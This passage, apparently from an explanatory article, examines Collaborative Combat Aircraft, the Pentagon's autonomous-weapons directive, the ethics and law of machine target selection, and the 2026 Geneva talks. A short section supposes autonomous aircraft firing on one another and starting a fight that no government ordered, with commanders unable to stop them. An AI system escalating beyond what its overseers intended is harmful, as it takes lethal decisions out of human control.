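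Finding risks can be a sign of careful work, so the six are not necessarily a bad result. The three are more worrying, because the directive requires the weapons it covers to be monitored for changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests. But GAO surveyed only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and NPR's account doesn't mention the CCA. The survey can't show how common these problems are or whether the CCA has them.

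Staffing was a clearer problem. In 2023 the Pentagon division that helps teams apply the principles had permission to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and define the oversight office's duties more clearly, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

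The independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has lost far more people. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration's 2027 request would also cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Hegseth has argued that slow staff procedures hold back military AI and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

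The directive gives this office much of the responsibility for checking autonomous weapons. The office sets standards for operational tests, approves the test plans of the largest programmes, and decides when changed software needs more testing. The Senate bill would give it more duties. Several suppliers and frequent updates could quickly increase the number of CCA software versions to check while the number of people available to check them falls.

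## Should such an aircraft ever choose its own targets?

The case for letting a CCA choose its own targets is strongest in a fight between military aircraft over open sea and weakest in a strike on the ground, where civilians may be nearby and soldiers may be trying to surrender. Directive 3000.09 would allow either use if senior officials approved the weapon, but the Air Force has promised that a person will decide on every weapon release. The dispute is whether the Air Force should ever give up that promise, for example by letting a pilot order a CCA to attack any enemy fighter in an area.

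### The case for allowing it

Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, told the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023, "If you have a human in the loop, you will lose." He thought people could supervise the AI but would be too slow if they intervened. A few weeks earlier, he had told the New York Times that America's likely opponents would not insist on individual human decisions, and would gain a huge advantage if America did.

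In a long-range fight between two aircraft, the speed of the decision to fire matters less than Kendall suggested. The two jets in the earlier intercept get less than three miles closer during a ten-second wait for approval, which is a small fraction of the missile's range. The delay becomes serious when several CCAs request approval at the same time and the last waits minutes for an answer. Kendall's argument therefore applies best to a large battle, such as one over Taiwan, with more aircraft than the pilots can attend to.

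Jamming is a better reason to let a CCA choose its own targets, because an enemy could disarm any CCA that must hold fire whenever it loses its link. CSIS also argues that indefinite caution "is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every attack. It is reasonable to fear an opponent that has given up human control, but the evidence does not yet establish that one exists. The same CSIS paper concludes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, in August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people.

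Software might also make fewer mistakes than frightened people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in his 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when a person would shoot. Two airliner disasters show what fear and haste can do:

- In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.
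- In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence operator shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. An Iranian general said that the operator took it for a cruise missile, couldn't reach his superiors for approval and had ten seconds to decide.

*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) reports that human drone pilots also suffer from fatigue and distress, which slow their reactions and cause mistakes. None of this shows that software would have judged the airliners correctly, and software misled the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003. The patience that Arkin describes comes from having nobody aboard, so a pilot who directs a CCA from a safe distance can wait too.

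Michael Schmitt, who then taught at the US Naval War College, set out the legal defence of the American approach in a 2013 article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*. He argued that a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers is not unlawful in itself, because a commander can use it where there are no civilians. His examples included tanks in a remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. This defence doesn't depend on software being better than people. On this view, governments should judge each weapon and each use instead of banning the whole category. The directive takes roughly this case-by-case approach.

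### The case against

The law of war sets three main tests for an attack. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including calling off an attack when the facts change. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that deciding to attack therefore involves more than identifying a target.

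Software might eventually get good at distinction, at least for objects such as tanks and fighters. Proportionality is harder, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The value of destroying a bridge also depends on what the commander plans to do the next day. Defenders of autonomy reply that a commander can make this judgement beforehand and give the software a limit, such as attacking only where it detects no civilians. That works as long as the situation stays close to what the commander expected and the sensors can detect any civilians present.

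The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, also has a moral objection. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said before the November talks that it is wrong for an algorithm to determine who lives and dies, and that better technology can't fix this, according to WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026). The usual reply is that soldiers who fire artillery don't consider their victims as individuals either. A pilot who approves a symbol on a screen after one second hardly does so. This weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because the pilot at least had the chance to refuse. The objection is most convincing against weapons that seek out people who match a description, which the ICRC wants to ban.

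Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, raised a different problem in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, and he considered three candidates:

- **The designers** may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong target. The more it makes its own choices, the less its behaviour is theirs.
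- **The commander** sent the machine but couldn't predict or control what it would choose.
- **The machine** can't suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical because nobody can fairly be blamed for what they do. He compared them to child soldiers, who act independently of the adults in charge but aren't fully responsible for their actions.

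Schmitt replied that a person still decides to launch the weapon and can be guilty of a crime if that decision was reckless. Kendall argued similarly at the Reagan forum that laws apply to people rather than machines, so the task is to hold people accountable for what AI does. Sparrow accepted that a commander can take responsibility for a known risk, such as artillery landing off target, but he thought holding the commander responsible became less fair as the machine became more independent.

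The reply works fairly well for a CCA, because a pilot who orders attacks on one type of fighter, in one area, for 20 minutes can foresee most of what will follow. It works less well for mistakes that nobody could foresee, but human decisions also leave gaps in accountability. No court convicted anyone for the 1994 shootdown of two American Black Hawks, and US Central Command cleared the Patriot crew. A government can still compensate victims' families when nobody goes to prison, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner.

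In the human cases, investigators had people to question. They could ask the Vincennes crew why they thought the airliner was descending, whereas learned software may leave only a record of its inputs and outputs. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association. The principle is sensible, but the phrase doesn't specify whether the commander or the operator is responsible for an attack that neither chose. Zampaglione and colleagues also warn of a "moral buffer", where the machine's role makes the people behind it feel less responsible.

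### A fight over open sea

Suppose an F-22 pilot orders two CCAs to attack any enemy fighter in a stretch of open sea for the next 20 minutes, and then loses contact with them. There are no houses below and no crowds for an enemy to hide in. The CCAs may have to fire a missile within a minute or two. Schmitt thought autonomous weapons would be lawful in conditions close to these.

The objection about telling targets apart is much weaker when nearly everything in the area is hostile. In the earlier example, software that was right 99 percent of the time got about one in six "hostile" labels wrong, because only 5 of the 100 aircraft were hostile. If 95 of them are hostile, the same software gets only about one in 1,900 wrong. A commander can reduce mistakes more by choosing the right place and time than by waiting for better software.

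Airliners can undo this advantage. Busy air routes cross the seas around Taiwan, and many civilian aircraft could still be in the air in the first hours of a war. If half the aircraft in the area are harmless, one "hostile" label in a hundred is wrong. Airliners broadcast their identity, and software could follow a rule never to fire at anything that does so, perhaps more reliably than a frightened crew would. But an enemy pilot could imitate an airliner's signal, in breach of the law of war, and after a few such tricks commanders might relax the rule. The rule also wouldn't protect an airliner whose transmitter had failed.

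CCAs that run the same software may also repeat one another's mistakes. If they have lost their communication links, nobody can tell them to stop after the first mistake.

A damaged enemy jet that turns for home is usually still a lawful target, because retreating is not surrendering and the jet could return after repairs. A 1976 US Air Force pamphlet on the law of war observed that pilots often pursue disabled aircraft until they are destroyed, since nobody can check their condition or enforce a surrender. But the law protects crew members who parachute from an aircraft in distress and pilots who clearly surrender, perhaps by radio. Software that does not monitor for signs of surrender would miss them.

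A human pilot might let the damaged jet go even when the law allows the shot. The jet may be heading for a neutral country that the United States wants to keep out of the war, or the missile may be more useful against an undamaged enemy aircraft. Planners could write rules for some of these situations, but not all.

The moral objection also applies in this case if the target has a crew, although whether a person or software chose the target may matter little to an enemy pilot facing a long-range missile. It doesn't apply if the target is another uncrewed aircraft, but a CCA may be unable to tell at long range whether anyone is aboard. On balance, an order limited to military aircraft, a small area and a short time looks defensible in a major war, provided civilian traffic has cleared and tests have shown that the software can recognise the aircraft that remain. Without those conditions, the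 gain in speed doesn't justify the risk.

### A strike on the ground

The first CCAs are meant mainly for air combat, but the Air Force is also considering using them to attack ground targets. Suppose a CCA is hunting for a mobile missile launcher in an area with villages and roads. The launcher is clearly military, but it may be parked next to a clinic, or refugees may be walking past it when the CCA arrives. The pilot who gave the order half an hour earlier couldn't have weighed the refugees' lives against the value of the launcher, because they weren't there yet.

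The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a military target while it carries soldiers and is civilian again once they get off, though it looks the same throughout. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out attacks on the bus, but wouldn't protect people standing next to a missile launcher.

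Surrender is also much more likely on the ground. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Hinds worries that a weapon may be unable to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or giving up. (The station spells her name differently.) People can surrender even to a drone if someone is watching. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers waved white cloths at a small US Navy reconnaissance drone, and its operators understood from the video that they wanted to surrender.

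Keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee mercy, though. It helps only if that person has the evidence, the time and the will to spare someone. In February 2007 an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men were trying to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people can't surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed the men, according to a US military log that WikiLeaks published. The United Nations attributes 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, WUWM reports, although people still control them remotely.

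The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) answers the claim that new weapons will be more humane by pointing to the widespread devastation in today's most technologically advanced wars. That devastation is a fair warning against optimism, but it doesn't show how much of the harm autonomy caused, because commanders chose many of the targets in those wars.

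The need for speed is usually a weaker reason to let an aircraft choose its own targets on the ground than in the air. A launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but that is enough time for a person to study video of it if the link works. Jamming can still break the link, and the best candidate for an exception to human approval is an enemy radar that is transmitting. Israel's Harpy drone, which entered service decades ago, searches for radar signals and dives into their source without an operator's approval. Even then, the signal doesn't show whether civilians are nearby. For other ground targets near civilians, a person should have to look at current evidence before each attack, and the CCA should return to base if it can't reach one.

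### Do leaders fight more readily when no pilot is at risk?

In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, the General Assembly warned that they could lower the threshold for conflict, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The worry applies to any uncrewed aircraft, whether a person or a machine picks its targets, because a leader who sends one has no crew to lose or rescue. When Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, CSIS reports.

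American drone strikes in Pakistan support the worry. The United States carried out more than 100 in 2010 alone, though it was not at war with Pakistan. Washington would probably have hesitated to send crewed bombers so often, but nobody can know how many strikes it would have made without drones. The comparison with CCAs is also imperfect, because a CCA normally flies with a crewed fighter, whose pilot would still be at risk. The comparison would be closer if the Air Force sent CCAs out alone.

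Having no one aboard may make a crisis easier to stop once it has started. For a 2022 article, *Wargame of Drones*, the MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran the same crisis game with different groups of national security professionals. In some games the enemy shot down a drone, and in others a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone retaliated less, and a separate survey experiment gave similar results. The design is unusually good for a wargame because only the type of aircraft changed, though players don't face real voters or grieving families.

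Two pairs of incidents fit his finding:

- In October 2015 Turkey shot down a drone that American officials believed was Russian. Moscow denied that it was, and little followed. In November Turkey shot down a crewed Russian Su-24. One of its two crew members died, along with a marine on the rescue mission, and Russia imposed economic sanctions.
- In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Global Hawk drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment and said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. An Iranian general said that his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft nearby, with 35 people aboard.

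The general's remark also suggests a drawback. If governments expect mild retaliation, they may shoot at drones more often, and each shot is another chance for a mistake. More importantly, all this evidence concerns attacks on drones. If a CCA fires first and kills a foreign pilot, the other side will have a death to avenge, even though the CCA had no one aboard.

### What happens when two autonomous aircraft meet

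Two aircraft following rules that their governments consider defensive can start a fight that neither government ordered. Suppose an American CCA may fire on any aircraft that locks its radar onto it, and a Chinese drone locks its radar onto anything that comes within 40 miles. When the two meet on patrol, the Chinese drone locks on, the American one fires, and the commanders find out afterwards. Human pilots can also misread each other, but they may hesitate, call for instructions or notice that the other aircraft seems to be on a routine patrol.

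The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explored such a crisis in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The scenario involved the United States, Japan and China, and players could change how much autonomy their forces had. Some used more autonomous settings to show resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. A single exploratory game like this can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

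There is no public record of two autonomous combat aircraft fighting each other in a real crisis. Until there is better evidence, it is sensible to keep a stricter rule in peacetime than in war, because when no battle is under way a faster shot brings little benefit and a mistaken one could start a war.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

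An expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented them to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At that meeting, Russia said it saw no need for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced late changes. In one such change, made in the final week, the chair removed a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law, because countries couldn't agree whether its obligations should be firm, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

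American opposition to international rules on autonomous weapons has hardened. In 2023 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. In October 2026, 163 countries backed another non-binding resolution, which called for negotiations on rules. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

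The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a rulebook, but the United States offered five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Early on 21 November, delegates agreed to two years of talks. The expert group must develop an agreement in that time and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the talks could still lead to a treaty but the United States and Russia can each prevent one.

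### Would the proposed rules cover these aircraft?

Whether a CCA would count as an autonomous weapon under the expert group's text depends largely on what the aircraft is able to do, which the Air Force has not disclosed. Shortly before the group adopted the text by consensus, In den Bosch explained that it defines autonomous weapons by capability rather than purpose, according to an automatic UN transcript. The definition covers a weapon that finds individual targets itself when people have named only a category, but not one that attacks a particular formation people have picked out.

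This is close to the distinction in Directive 3000.09, but the directive classifies weapons by the modes the Pentagon intends them to have. A CCA that could choose its own targets, but that the Air Force used only against targets a pilot had selected, might therefore count as autonomous in Geneva but semi-autonomous under the directive.

Some countries see a loophole in the exclusion for a chosen formation. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Ireland argued an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer and farther a weapon travels. Bangladesh wanted the words "group of specific targets" instead of "specific group of targets", to make clear that a person had chosen each target. Both points matter for a CCA pursuing four jets that have split up.

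The December 2025 draft of the expert text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would not ban autonomous weapons in general, but it would prohibit their use if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, including limits on targets, time and area. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged countries to keep the provisions on human control and add a ban on systems that target people. The ICRC also wants that ban. The table applies these positions to four possible orders.

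| Order to a CCA | Expert group's approach | ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Attack these four jets | Probably outside the definition | No specific ban |
| Attack any enemy fighter in this area | Covered, but allowed if its effects can be anticipated and limited | Allowed, with limits on area, time and scale |
| Attack any missile launcher in this area | Covered, but harder to justify near civilians | Allowed in principle, with the same limits |
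| Attack any armed person in this area | Covered, with no separate ban on targeting people | Banned |

The ICRC would allow some autonomous weapons, as the second row shows. Its proposed ban covers weapons whose target profile represents a person, whereas a fighter is an object that is military by nature, even with a pilot inside. Warships and tanks also have crews, and the ICRC lists both as acceptable kinds of target. Human Rights Watch's brief statement does not make clear whether a weapon that attacks a crewed jet "targets people".

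Even a binding protocol would apply to the United States only if it joined. Countries that lose patience could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s, but the United States never joined that treaty. The existing law of war already binds American forces, so a commander who sent a CCA to find and attack targets on its own would have to be able to show that its attacks would be lawful.
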